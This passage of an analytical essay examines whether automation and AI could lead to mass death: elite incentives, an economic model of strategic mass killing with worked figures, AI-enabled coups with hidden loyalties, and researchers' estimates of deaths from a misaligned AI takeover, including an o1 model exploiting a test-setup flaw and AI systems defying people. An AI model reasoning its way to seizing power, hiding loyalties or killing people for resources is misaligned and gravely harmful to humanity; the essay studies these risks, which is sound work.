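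Rivalry within the elite has often helped ordinary people. Some economists think it explains the spread of voting better than fear of revolution does, since competing factions looked for support among people who couldn't yet vote. Carvalho accepts that citizens may have to rely on a sympathetic faction. But a faction that could build its own workers and soldiers would need followers less. *Extreme power concentration* argues that automation shifts power towards the owners of capital even when many rivals remain. Rivals might still protect people as a side effect, because each would want to stop the others from seizing everything. But a war between them could kill many bystanders.

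### Whether voters can act first

In democracies, people could write their protections into law while governments still depend on them. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* expects the politics of AI to differ from those of an ordinary recession. Voters would see a small group getting extremely rich while they themselves were shut out of a booming economy, and they might be angry enough to stop the boom before it arrived. In that case, the fear of unrest would have the same effect as it did in the nineteenth century, before robots could replace soldiers.

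Duvenaud doubts that voting would achieve much, because politicians would promise to protect jobs and then find that they had no effective way to slow automation without falling behind other countries. Duvenaud compares this to nuclear weapons, which countries built without holding referendums. Drago and Laine make a similar argument about a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), since a country that taxed AI heavily to fund one could lose ground to a country that did not. The argument seems more convincing for jobs than for income, because competition has not stopped rich countries from having very different levels of tax and welfare.

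The inequality that makes voters angry can also weaken their influence. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* warns that falling demand for labour could make inequality much worse, and that high inequality weakens democracy by giving elites more influence. The economist Paul Krugman thinks AI would have done limited harm in the more equal America of the 1950s and 1960s, but is arriving in a country where a few billionaires already have enormous political influence.

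The proposed remedies try to preserve people's bargaining power while they still have it. Carvalho proposes competition rules that limit how much of the economy anyone can control, and AI systems owned by countries outside the United States. Carvalho would also choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils, so that ordinary citizens could defend their interests against a narrow elite. Drago and Laine would rather build technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. That could delay the loss of bargaining power, but it can't prevent it if full automation arrives.

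Gradual disempowerment came to public attention only in October 2026, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced it to a general audience and reported that researchers wanted preparations to begin now. Acting early is an option mainly for people in democracies. Autocracies can adopt the same machines, and their citizens cannot vote for protection first.

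## Whether a powerful group would choose to kill

Neglect rarely shrinks a population by much. Rulers who no longer needed people could probably cause a collapse only by killing them, or by taking the land and energy they live on. Writers have imagined such an extermination for decades, mostly without asking what the killers would gain. Economists have asked this question about past mass killings, in which large numbers of defenceless people were deliberately killed outside combat.

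### Kaczynski, Joy and Frase

*Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995) contains a well-known early version of the idea, and calls the Industrial Revolution and its consequences a disaster. "FC" was the pseudonym of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and terrorist known as the Unabomber. He threatened to send another bomb unless The New York Times or The Washington Post printed the text. The Post printed it in September 1995, after the Attorney General and the director of the FBI recommended doing so.

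In one passage, Kaczynski supposed that machines can do everything better than people. If the machines also make all the decisions, he thought, nobody can guess the result. If people keep control, he thought a tiny elite will hold it and everyone else will be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest died out, and a soft-hearted one might keep them comfortable and harmless, like domestic animals. Kaczynski gave no evidence for these claims and did not say which kind of elite to expect.

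*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the passage to a much wider audience. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which named the author only on the next page. Joy condemned the bombings, which had killed three people and badly injured a friend of his, but saw "some merit in the reasoning". His own argument is mostly about a different danger, that new technologies will let individuals or small groups cause enormous destruction.

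Joy also quotes a milder view from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec expected that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. But he thought governments could use taxes to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long time.

The harsher of the two unequal futures in Peter Frase's *Four Futures* is "exterminism", his term for the extermination of unneeded people. Frase explained his reasoning to Karlin in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*. Bosses and workers have always fought over who gets what, but they have also needed each other, and with robots, bosses would no longer need workers. If goods were plentiful, the rich could charge for access to them. If a damaged environment made goods scarce, a decent life for everyone would mean a lower standard of living for the elite.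 In that case, Frase expects the rich to retreat behind walls and drones and either leave everyone else to die of disease, disasters and wars over resources, or kill them outright.

Frase bases his argument on a mixture of social theory and science fiction, and Szetela notes in a review of the book that Frase isn't interested in which of the futures is most likely. Exterminism also requires machines that are both good enough to replace nearly all workers and unable to relieve the scarcity.

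Samothrakis (2018), in *Viewpoint*, traces the idea of exterminism from Kaczynski through Joy to Frase, but expects better machines to lengthen working hours first, as early industrial machines did. Peasants had worked about 180 days a year, while factory workers put in 69 hours a week for almost the whole year. Samothrakis accepts that there is a case for expecting exterminism once machines match human versatility and cost less to reproduce than people. Samothrakis guessed that machines with human-like qualities were at least a century away, which now looks much too long.

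Writers who expect extermination tend to describe the unneeded masses as both helpless and threatening. Frase, quoted by Szetela, says that the poor would be "merely a danger and an inconvenience" to a ruling class that didn't exploit their labour. But machines that could kill billions could presumably also put down any revolt, so the elite would have much less to fear from leaving the poor alone. The elite would need another motive for killing them, such as competition for land or the poor's claim on the elite's income.

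### What killers stand to gain

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models such motives economically. In the model, groups in a country compete for its wealth and decide whether to fight and whether to kill civilians. A ruling group that kills members of another group keeps a larger share of future rents, such as income from oil, but loses whatever the victims would have produced.

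A simplified version of the trade-off works like this:

1. The country earns rents of *R* dollars a year. The ruling group has *n* members and the other group has *m*.
2. Laws or agreements oblige the rulers to share. The other group receives the fraction *λ × m ÷ (n + m)* of the rents. The number *λ* is 1 if the rulers must give everyone an equal share and 0 if they owe the other group nothing.
3. Members of the other group also work, and the rulers collect *p* dollars a year from each of them in taxes or profits.
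4. If the rulers kill *k* people, the other group's claim on the rents shrinks, and the rulers lose *p* dollars a year for each victim.

*rulers' yearly gain = λ × R × [m ÷ (n + m) − (m − k) ÷ (n + m − k)] − p × k*

In purely material terms, a powerful group benefits from killing if this gain, added up over future years, outweighs the resources and risks involved in the killing itself, including the forces needed and the risk of retaliation or punishment.

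Suppose that the ruling group has six million members, the other group has four million, and rents of $20 billion a year are divided equally among everyone. The other group receives 40% of the rents, or $8 billion. If the rulers killed two million of its members, the remaining two million would be a quarter of the population and receive $5 billion. The rulers would gain $3 billion a year in rents, or $1,500 per victim, but would lose whatever the victims had earned them. They would be worse off overall if each victim had earned them $2,000 a year, and $2 billion a year better off if each had earned them $500.

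| Rents per year | Duty to share (λ) | Rents gained per year | Rulers gain only if each victim earned them less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1 | $3 billion | $1,500 a year |
| $20 billion | 0.5 | $1.5 billion | $750 a year |
| $5 billion | 1 | $0.75 billion | $375 a year |
| $20 billion | 0 | Nothing | They never gain |

Esteban and colleagues predict that mass killing is most likely where rents are large and labour is unproductive. They also predict more of it where institutions constrain how rulers share the rents, and where society is polarised, meaning roughly that it is divided into a few large, hostile groups. Killing a tiny minority would gain the killers little, because its claim on the rents is small.

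Comparisons between countries and between ethnic groups both supported the model's predictions, including the role of oil, gas and diamonds. The comparison of ethnic groups is more useful because countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways, whereas two groups under the same government share much of their history. But researchers count only a few dozen mass killings since 1945, depending on the definition, so any estimate rests on a small number of cases. Most governments with large resource rents have never committed one, so a link between oil and killing is little help in predicting what any particular ruler will do.

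The result is compatible with Eibl and Hertog's finding that oil-rich rulers who faced subversive movements provided more welfare. Oil gives rulers more to lose, and they can respond to a threat by buying people off or by killing them.

Germany's need for labour in the Second World War protected some of its captives but not others. About two million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German hands by early 1942, many of them from hunger. The death rate then fell, partly because the government decided it needed the prisoners as workers. But in November 1943 the SS shot more than 40,000 Jewish forced labourers around Lublin in two days, although the German war effort was short of workers. Being useful may protect people from killers who mainly want wealth, but it offers little protection from those who hate or fear them.

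### How a duty to share can backfire

The last row of the table shows that a rule meant to protect a group can put it in danger. In the model, rulers who owe people nothing already keep all the rents, so they can only lose by killing workers. If they must share the rents, each person has a claim that the rulers could cancel by killing that person.

Rwanda may be an example of a group that killed rather than share power. In August 1993 its government signed a peace agreement that required it to share power with a mostly Tutsi rebel movement. The agreement threatened the hold that extremists in the government and army had on the state and its income. Eight months later, those extremists began a genocide that killed at least half a million Tutsi. Racism and fear after three years of civil war were also causes, and we can't tell from this case how much the requirement to share power contributed.

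Plans to share the income from machines would create the same incentive. If a public fund divides a fixed sum equally among all residents, each payment rises when there are fewer residents. Alaska's oil fund works roughly like this, and it has not led to killings because the state that pays the dividend also enforces the law against murder. The incentive becomes dangerous when rulers must share but no one can punish them for killing, or when they expect to have to share soon and can still act first.

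The form of the promise also matters. If the other group in the example received 40% of the rents whatever its size, the rulers would gain nothing by killing half of it, because the survivors would each receive twice as much. The rulers could keep the money only by killing the whole group, so the promise would protect against a partial massacre but arguably not against extermination.

### When people's work is worth nothing

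Full automation would push *p*, the amount that rulers earn from each person's work, towards zero. The rulers in the example would then gain $3 billion a year from two million deaths and lose no production. Taken literally, the model implies that killing is profitable whenever rulers owe people anything and can kill them cheaply enough. That would support the most pessimistic reading of the argument from automation, including Carvalho's end state.

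The model is a poor guide to a very rich world with no workers. Esteban and colleagues tested it on societies where nearly every adult did some useful work, and where even the least productive people, such as poor farmers, had some economic value. Low productivity also goes together with weak states, poor schools and recent wars, each of which might lead to mass killing on its own. A relationship found among poor countries may not hold in such a different world.

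Automation would probably also change *λ*. People can claim a share of the rents partly because they can strike, vote or revolt. If machines made these futile, rulers could stop paying, and would then gain nothing by killing people who received nothing. The Gulf monarchies suggest how this works, since their migrant workers have almost no claim on the oil money and the governments can send home those they no longer want. On this reasoning, the danger would be greatest during the transition, when people's work had lost its value but rulers still had to share the rents with them.

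Extra money also matters less to people who already have a great deal of it. A family with an income of $100 million a year would hardly notice another $1 million. As the elite gets richer, its decision therefore depends more on factors the simplified formula leaves out, such as guilt, habit, the risk of failure and what other powerful people would do. When *p* is zero and extra rents are worth almost nothing to the elite, the model no longer gives a clear answer.

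### The cost of keeping everyone alive

Even slight sympathy could be enough for a powerful group to keep people alive, as long as supporting them stayed cheap. Giving everyone $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would cost $9 trillion a year. That would be a shrinking share of output as the economy grew, unless land and energy became scarce. The table also shows the cost of giving everyone a more comfortable $30 a day, roughly a poverty line for rich countries.

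| Share of world output needed | At today's output | At ten times that | At a hundred times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 a day for everyone | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| $30 a day for everyone | 80% | 8% | 0.8% |
| The goods that $3 buys today, if land and energy become scarce | 8% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The last row assumes that $1 of the $3 pays for land and energy, directly or through the price of food, and that this part rises in proportion to output while the other $2 stays constant. If output grows a hundredfold, keeping a person alive costs $102 a day. However rich the world becomes, the total cost of keeping people alive never falls much below 3% of output, because the land they live on would be increasingly valuable to someone else.

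The production formula used earlier to show how wages can fall gives a similar answer. Cropland covers about 12% of the world's land. If landowners receive 30% of output and all land is equally useful, taking that 12% away from the machines would reduce their output by about 4%:

*1 − 0.88^0.3 ≈ 0.04*

A few per cent of output is less than many countries now spend on pensions alone, so an elite with any sympathy could afford it easily. An elite that wanted to build as many machines as possible might still resent losing so much land, though a very rich economy could farm more productively and grow the same food on a smaller area.

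Governments have planned to kill enormous numbers of people over scarce resources. In 1941, German officials intended to seize the harvests of the occupied Soviet Union for their own army and population. They expected tens of millions of people to starve, and several million did. The planners feared that Germany would run out of food during the war, and they regarded the victims as racially inferior. An elite that could feed everyone for a few per cent of its output would be under much less pressure to kill for resources, but it could still despise the people it ruled.

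### What has held killers back

The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, but a population collapse would require more than half of humanity to die. Modern governments have hardly ever killed more than about a quarter of their own people. The Khmer Rouge came close to that in Cambodia, where about 1.5 to 2 million of roughly 8 million people died between 1975 and 1979. Some groups have suffered much higher losses. The Holocaust killed about two thirds of Europe's Jews.

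Mass killing has required many people to carry it out. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that around 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide. A regime that wanted to kill nearly everyone would have to recruit from its intended victims and order soldiers to shoot their own families. This obstacle is probably the main reason exterminations have been limited to particular groups, and automated forces would remove it.

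Individual conscience has been a much weaker barrier to killing. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who didn't feel able to shoot the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of some 500 accepted at once, though more dropped out after the shooting began. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters, and the army opened fire without him. Soldiers who refuse seem to stop rulers only when whole units join them.

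Shooting people at close range distressed many of the perpetrators, which was one reason the SS looked for methods that involved fewer perpetrators. Writing about Frase's book, the New Statesman says that drones and killer robots would let people keep their distance from a genocide, but that plenty of people have taken part in genocide without needing that distance.

Public protest has occasionally limited killing by governments. From 1939, the German government murdered disabled patients, partly on the grounds that they cost money and could not work. This is the closest precedent for killing people because they are economically useless. By August 1941 the central programme had killed about 70,000 people. Hitler then halted it, after protests by Bishop Clemens von Galen and others, because the regime wanted public support for the war. The killing continued less openly in hospitals until 1945.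 Rulers with automated armies and factories would need less public support, so even this limited protection might disappear.

Armed opponents have stopped more killing than protest has. Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge, a rebel army ended the genocide in Rwanda, and the Allies defeated Germany. All of them came too late for most of the victims and fought largely for reasons other than stopping the killing. Automation might make a murderous government impossible to overthrow, but it might also let other countries intervene without risking their own soldiers.

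Because the world is divided into many countries, one government can do only limited damage at home. India and China together have about 35% of the world's people, so even if both governments killed everyone they ruled, the world's population would not collapse. A collapse would require mass killing by several large governments or by one power that ruled most of the world, or a war that nobody managed to contain.

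Division within the elite offers similar protection, since a few generous owners could pay to keep everyone alive. If one person controlled all the machines, everyone else's survival would depend on that person's character.

### Seizing power with machines

Coup plotters normally need many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make such cooperation unnecessary.

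They see three main dangers. AI systems that replace officials and soldiers might be loyal to the head of a state or company rather than to the law. Someone who helps build the systems might give them secret loyalties, which could remain hidden after the systems spread through the army and government. A small group might also get sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons research.

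A coup of this kind could come well before full automation, while most people still had jobs, because it might require control of only the army, the police and the communications network. The new rulers would depend on human workers for some time, which would give those workers some protection. But the rulers could keep power while they automated the rest of the economy, and by then nobody could remove them.

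Most coups kill relatively few people, and someone who wants power usually wants people to rule. An AI-enabled coup would therefore increase the risk of mass killing mainly by removing the restraints that depend on rivals and on the consent of soldiers. A handful of people would then decide whether to kill, and they would not have been selected for kindness. Political struggles may even favour ruthless people, although being ruthless towards competitors is different from wanting billions of strangers dead.

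Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. Hibbard similarly proposed military AI with human values. Machines that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than human soldiers, who have often obeyed them. But whoever could retrain the machines could remove the safeguard from the whole army at once, which nobody can do with human soldiers.

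### War, desperation and people who want everyone dead

Mass death could also come from people who never decided that humanity was superfluous. Critch and Tsimerman tell three stories in which humans intend to kill and almost everyone dies:

- **States.** Automation makes countries self-sufficient, so they trade less and come to see one another as expendable. They guard their borders with millions of drones that retaliate under fixed rules. One violation triggers another, leaders fear looking weak if they back down, and the machines continue to fight as people die out.
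- **Companies.** Robotics companies acquire their own mines, factories and defences, and their staff become more loyal to them than to their countries. Fighting breaks out between companies and governments. One desperate company releases a lethal disease, hoping to use its vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the negotiations fail.
- **Individuals.** People become used to committing atrocities in realistic simulated worlds. Small groups that want to end humanity use the simulations to rehearse a worldwide attack, and then carry it out.

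The story about states applies the argument from automation to countries instead of classes. Governments that no longer need foreign workers and goods have less reason to keep the peace. This seems more plausible than exterminism in one respect, since no leader has to want most of the world dead. But governments would still have to leave machines in charge of retaliation while their own populations were dying. The story about companies requires governments to fail for years to stop private firms from building what amount to armies, although states have usually guarded their control of armed force closely.

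An individual who wants to kill everyone doesn't care whether people are economically useful. But until now, such a person would have needed many skilled accomplices, any of whom might refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. AI assistants could replace those accomplices, just as robot soldiers could replace a ruler's army. In 2000, Joy similarly feared that knowledge alone would let small groups do what had once taken a large state programme, and he thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. No small group has since caused deaths on anything like the scale he feared.

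Critch and Tsimerman suggest that some people might want to kill everyone to punish humanity for genocide or environmental damage, to end suffering, to have AI replace humans and make a fresh start, or to show ultimate power. People with such wishes do exist, but it is hard to say how many would act on them. Critch and Tsimerman mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which is weak evidence of any intent to kill because it asks people to stop having children. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is a more worrying case. It was well funded and had thousands of members, trained scientists and a leader who preached the end of the world, but it found large-scale killing difficult. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 14 people.

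The risk depends on how many people have the means as well as on how many have the wish:

*attempts per year = people with the means × chance that each will try in a given year*

If 10,000 people had the means and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, the world could expect one attempt a century. With ten million such people, it could expect ten a year. These numbers are invented, and an attempt could fail at many points, as Aum's efforts did. But a danger that is negligible when only a few specialists have the ability could become serious if AI gave it to anyone who asked. Limiting access to that ability is probably easier than finding the few people who would use it.

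## Whether AI systems that took over would leave people alive

People often treat a takeover by misaligned AI as the same thing as human extinction. But a takeover need not kill anyone, so the risk of mass death depends on two separate guesses:

*chance that a takeover kills most people = chance of a takeover × chance that most people die if one happens*

*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists the AI safety researcher's estimates of a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one. These estimates imply that about half of takeovers would kill most people. The ratio may be a little higher, because the 11% covers only the first ten years after machines make human labour obsolete.

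Estimates that combine death and disempowerment are harder to use. For example, the critical book review *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a 2.6% chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". Killing could account for most of that 2.6% or hardly any of it.

### The argument that almost everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known advocates of this view. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their two central points are that people are almost never the most efficient means to a goal and that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly.

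Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could use energy and matter to pursue almost any goal. It could burn plants and animals as fuel. It might also build a shell around the Sun to collect its light, which would freeze Earth even if the system never touched it. People would be a threat too, because anyone who had built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them would probably be easier than watching them forever. Trade wouldn't protect people for long, since the system could eventually turn the same matter into better trading partners.

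All of this assumes a system with no concern for people. In replies to critics, Soares stressed that the essay was not meant to show that AI would lack such concern, which is a separate step in the argument.

A common objection is that space is big enough for a superintelligence to leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky answered it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth catches only a tiny share of the Sun's light:

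*Earth's share = (Earth's radius ÷ twice its distance from the Sun)² = (6,400 km ÷ 300 million km)² ≈ 1 part in 2.2 billion*

The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, is about $77. He could easily give a stranger $77, but a stranger who asks won't necessarily get it. Likewise, needing only a small share of an AI's resources helps people only if the AI places some value on them. If it does, people need very little of the solar system's energy, because all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

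The argument also requires a system ambitious enough to want all that sunlight, though one such system could be enough. Yudkowsky expects companies to build one, because solving hard problems takes persistence and an easygoing AI would earn less money. In a security test in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. It found another flaw in the test setup, started the program itself and got the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but it doesn't show that the model wanted unlimited resources.

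### The argument that many would survive

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano agreed that a takeover could well involve billions of deaths but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. For the system, the main drawback of sparing people would be a delay of perhaps a month while it kept its factories from ruining the climate. A delay would reduce the resources available to a system trying to settle the universe, because cosmic expansion keeps carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. That process takes billions of years, so Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain the system only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources.

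A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and humanity spends more than that on things it barely cares about. A human elite in a very rich economy could support everyone with a small share of its wealth, and an AI system with whole galaxies within reach would need an even smaller share of its resources. Even a slight preference for or against people could therefore matter more than the resources at stake.

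Ryan Greenblatt made a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25%.

Greenblatt sees two reasons why AI systems might keep people alive. They might care about people a little, perhaps as a by-product of training. They might also expect a reward from someone else who cares, such as aliens they meet later. A stranger version of the second reason is acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. For example, people in a distant part of reality who had kept control of their AI might use some of their resources to further the goals of AI systems elsewhere that spared humans. A system that predicted this might spare people to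 earn the reward.

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive of either kind, and an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough to save most people from the side effects of industry. Together, these give about a 70% chance that slight motives save most people from those effects (0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.68). Greenblatt raises this to about 75% to allow for stronger motives and for systems that don't want to expand quickly. The table shows the deaths by cause.

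| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| Killing to gain or keep power, if industry has not caused extinction | 5% | About 25% die on average |
| A wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

Together these causes give a chance of extinction of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, an average of about 35% of people die:

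*0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51*

The result averages very different outcomes, from almost no deaths to extinction, so it isn't a forecast that half of humanity will die.

The 85% matters most and is the hardest number to defend. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance of even slight concern at 10–15% at most, and most of that came from trade with aliens. Soares has dismissed one form of acausal reasoning as "mumbojumbo". Nobody has observed trade of this kind, and an estimate that relies on it could be wrong by a very large factor.

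Greenblatt's own estimates have also changed. In 2023 they implied a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill literally everyone, and Greenblatt later lowered them. Greenblatt then raised them in a comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, putting the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity at about 35%, and the chance of something like extinction at about 25%.

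### How much a little concern would buy

An AI system that cared slightly about people might still not save them, depending on how it valued them. Suppose that saving Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of the billions within reach. A system that always set aside a billionth of its resources for people would give up the galaxy, because that share would be at least one galaxy, but a system that valued people as much as a thousand stars would not, because a galaxy contains about a hundred billion stars.

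Greenblatt expects something like the first kind of concern, and points out that even people who want to do as much good as possible would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Critics in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* reply that this may be a quirk of human minds, which aren't very sensitive to scale. Neither side has much evidence, since no mind that anyone can study has ever faced such a choice.

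In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that cared about humans might still not preserve them as they are. Even people who want to conserve nature might eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked humanity might similarly alter people to suit its other preferences. It might grant wishes too literally, including someone's wish for humanity to end. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

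In an interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would spare people if it cared about them even very slightly. But he thought that making an AI care slightly would be as hard as making it care completely, just as a computer that rarely runs Windows still needs all of the Windows software.

This is a good reason to doubt that people would live well under such a system, but a weaker reason to expect that they would all die, because several of the examples leave people alive in a world they would hate. The software comparison also assumes that engineers would have to build in concern for people deliberately. But Greenblatt thinks slight respect for what existing people want could emerge from ordinary commercial training, though nobody can tell whether it would survive as a system became more capable.

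### War between AI systems and killing during the takeover

Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason people would die. A single AI system ruling the world would lose almost nothing from a month's delay, but one of two evenly matched rivals could lose everything by falling a few days behind. Each rival might therefore take farmland or wreck the climate, even if both would have preferred to spare people. Soares expects one system to gain a decisive lead so quickly that no long struggle over resources occurs. That would remove Christiano's main cause of death, but everyone's survival would then depend on that system's goals.

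A system might also kill people to take power. This is more likely if the system is fairly weak, because missiles, sabotage or a rival AI would threaten it more. A very powerful system could easily keep people harmless without killing them.

AI systems would harm themselves by killing people they still needed to run power stations and chip factories. One participant in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects a hostile system to wait until robots can do this work and then release an engineered virus.

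Greenblatt doubts that mass killing would usually help an AI take over, because it rarely helps human coups and because a system that was steadily gaining influence could provoke a dangerous response by attacking early. But unlike most coup leaders, an AI might have no interest in ruling people. Another participant suggested that a system might start a nuclear war to weaken humanity. Greenblatt thinks even a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of the world's people.

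In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He thinks the middle outcome is unlikely because people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

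From these numbers Levin concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of humanity on average. The figure follows if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and half of humanity dies on average in the second:

*(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89*

On that reading, Levin rules out a takeover that kills almost nobody, so the high figure partly reflects how he defines a takeover. The comparison with airliners is also weak, because passengers are all in the same crash while people live in many different places. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, so a catastrophe can kill a large share of a population without killing nearly everyone.

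### What misbehaviour in 2026 can show

Levin also observes that when AI systems defy people today, they have usually slipped into a confused or openly malicious persona, and have rarely calculated that defiance would benefit them. If later systems fail in the same way, they might kill people even when doing so greatly harmed their own interests, so estimates of how many galaxies they would give up by sparing humanity may be a poor guide to what they would do.

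Misbehaviour of this kind shows that training does not fully control what AI systems do. That is mainly evidence about whether a takeover could happen. It is little help in predicting how many people would survive one, because no AI system has ever had the power to decide whether humanity survives. Friendly behaviour is limited evidence for the same reason. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people, who may seem to lack great ambitions only because nobody has ever offered them the universe.

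### Between extinction and survival

A takeover could also leave people alive in conditions that few would choose. Greenblatt suggests that AI systems might keep people in shelters while industry destroyed the environment outside. They might instead scan people's brains and run them as computer programs (uploads), which would probably take fewer resources. Soares accepts that AI systems might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and he does not rule out a small future for humanity on an asteroid or in an alien zoo.

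If AI systems kept only a million people alive in shelters, humanity would survive, but its population would have fallen by 99.99%. Debating only whether "everyone" dies can therefore leave out most of what matters for the size of the population.

It is also hard to decide which outcomes count as deaths. Greenblatt counts uploading someone's mind without consent as a death, unless the person would accept it after thinking it over. Another participant in the discussion thought that most people today would regard even an upload they would come to accept as closer to death than to survival. Greenblatt's 2023 estimates left out a slower outcome in which everyone lives a normal lifespan but human civilisation goes no further. If nobody had children, humanity would die out in little more than a century, even if nobody was killed.

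Both sides think that preserving only a small population would be a terrible outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that confining humanity to a terrarium would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Greenblatt thinks a takeover would probably make the future much worse even if everyone lived. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats a permanent loss of human influence as an existential risk even without an abrupt takeover. Even if some people were preserved, the outcome would count as an existential catastrophe unless people could one day regain control of their future.

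Greenblatt therefore thinks it makes little practical difference whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people. A critic of Soares replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. That seems right, and it is a reason not to describe death as nearly certain when the evidence supports only a serious risk.

### Rule by a few people or by AI

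A small group of people could also use AI to seize power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that this would be worse than a takeover by AI itself. His reasons are that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and that the people most likely to seize power are morally worse than average. Some of them might be sadistic or vengeful.

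A takeover by AI would be evidence that training had gone badly wrong. Davidson replies that the failure might be partial, because developers could fail to make a system accept human control but still give it fairly good values. But he admits that future systems will probably learn more from automated tasks, which reward results, and less from feedback that rewards kindness.

Davidson mostly compares how good the long-run future would be, rather than how many people would survive. One reader objected in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* that almost no one wants humanity to die out, that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, and that even a tyrant wants someone to admire or fear them. Another reader thought that a dictator with unlimited power might replace people with AI companions, and that Hitler could have killed more than 95% of humanity if he had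 no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

Human rule looks safer than AI rule if we consider only survival. A human ruler needs air, food and a tolerable climate, and so has a selfish reason to stop industry from making Earth uninhabitable. An AI system may need none of these. Some people would probably survive even under a murderous dictator, and their descendants might recover their freedom. But human rule protects humanity from extinction much better than it protects any particular person, because a ruler could live comfortably on an Earth with very few people.

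A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* considered what would follow if a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. If rule by AI would destroy all of the future's value, rule by a few people would destroy 10% of it. A human takeover that also made an AI takeover impossible would then be an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. Both assumptions are doubtful, because a coup that relied on an automated army could make an AI takeover easier, and a permanent dictatorship could destroy far more than 10% of the future's value.

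Attempts to prevent one kind of takeover can make the other more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) rejects both kinds, even if people would be materially well off. It warns against safety measures that give more control to a supposedly good AI, reduce competition between AI companies, or restrict advanced AI to a privileged few.

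## How seriously researchers take these scenarios

Researchers have not asked in any of the main surveys or forecasting tournaments how likely powerful people are to deliberately reduce the human population. They have asked about human extinction, disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, and people permanently losing control of their future. Many specialists think these outcomes are likely enough to worry about, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, and there is very little evidence to show whose are better.

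### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting exercise that lasted about five months. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They exchanged arguments in teams, revised their forecasts and could earn money for being accurate and persuasive.

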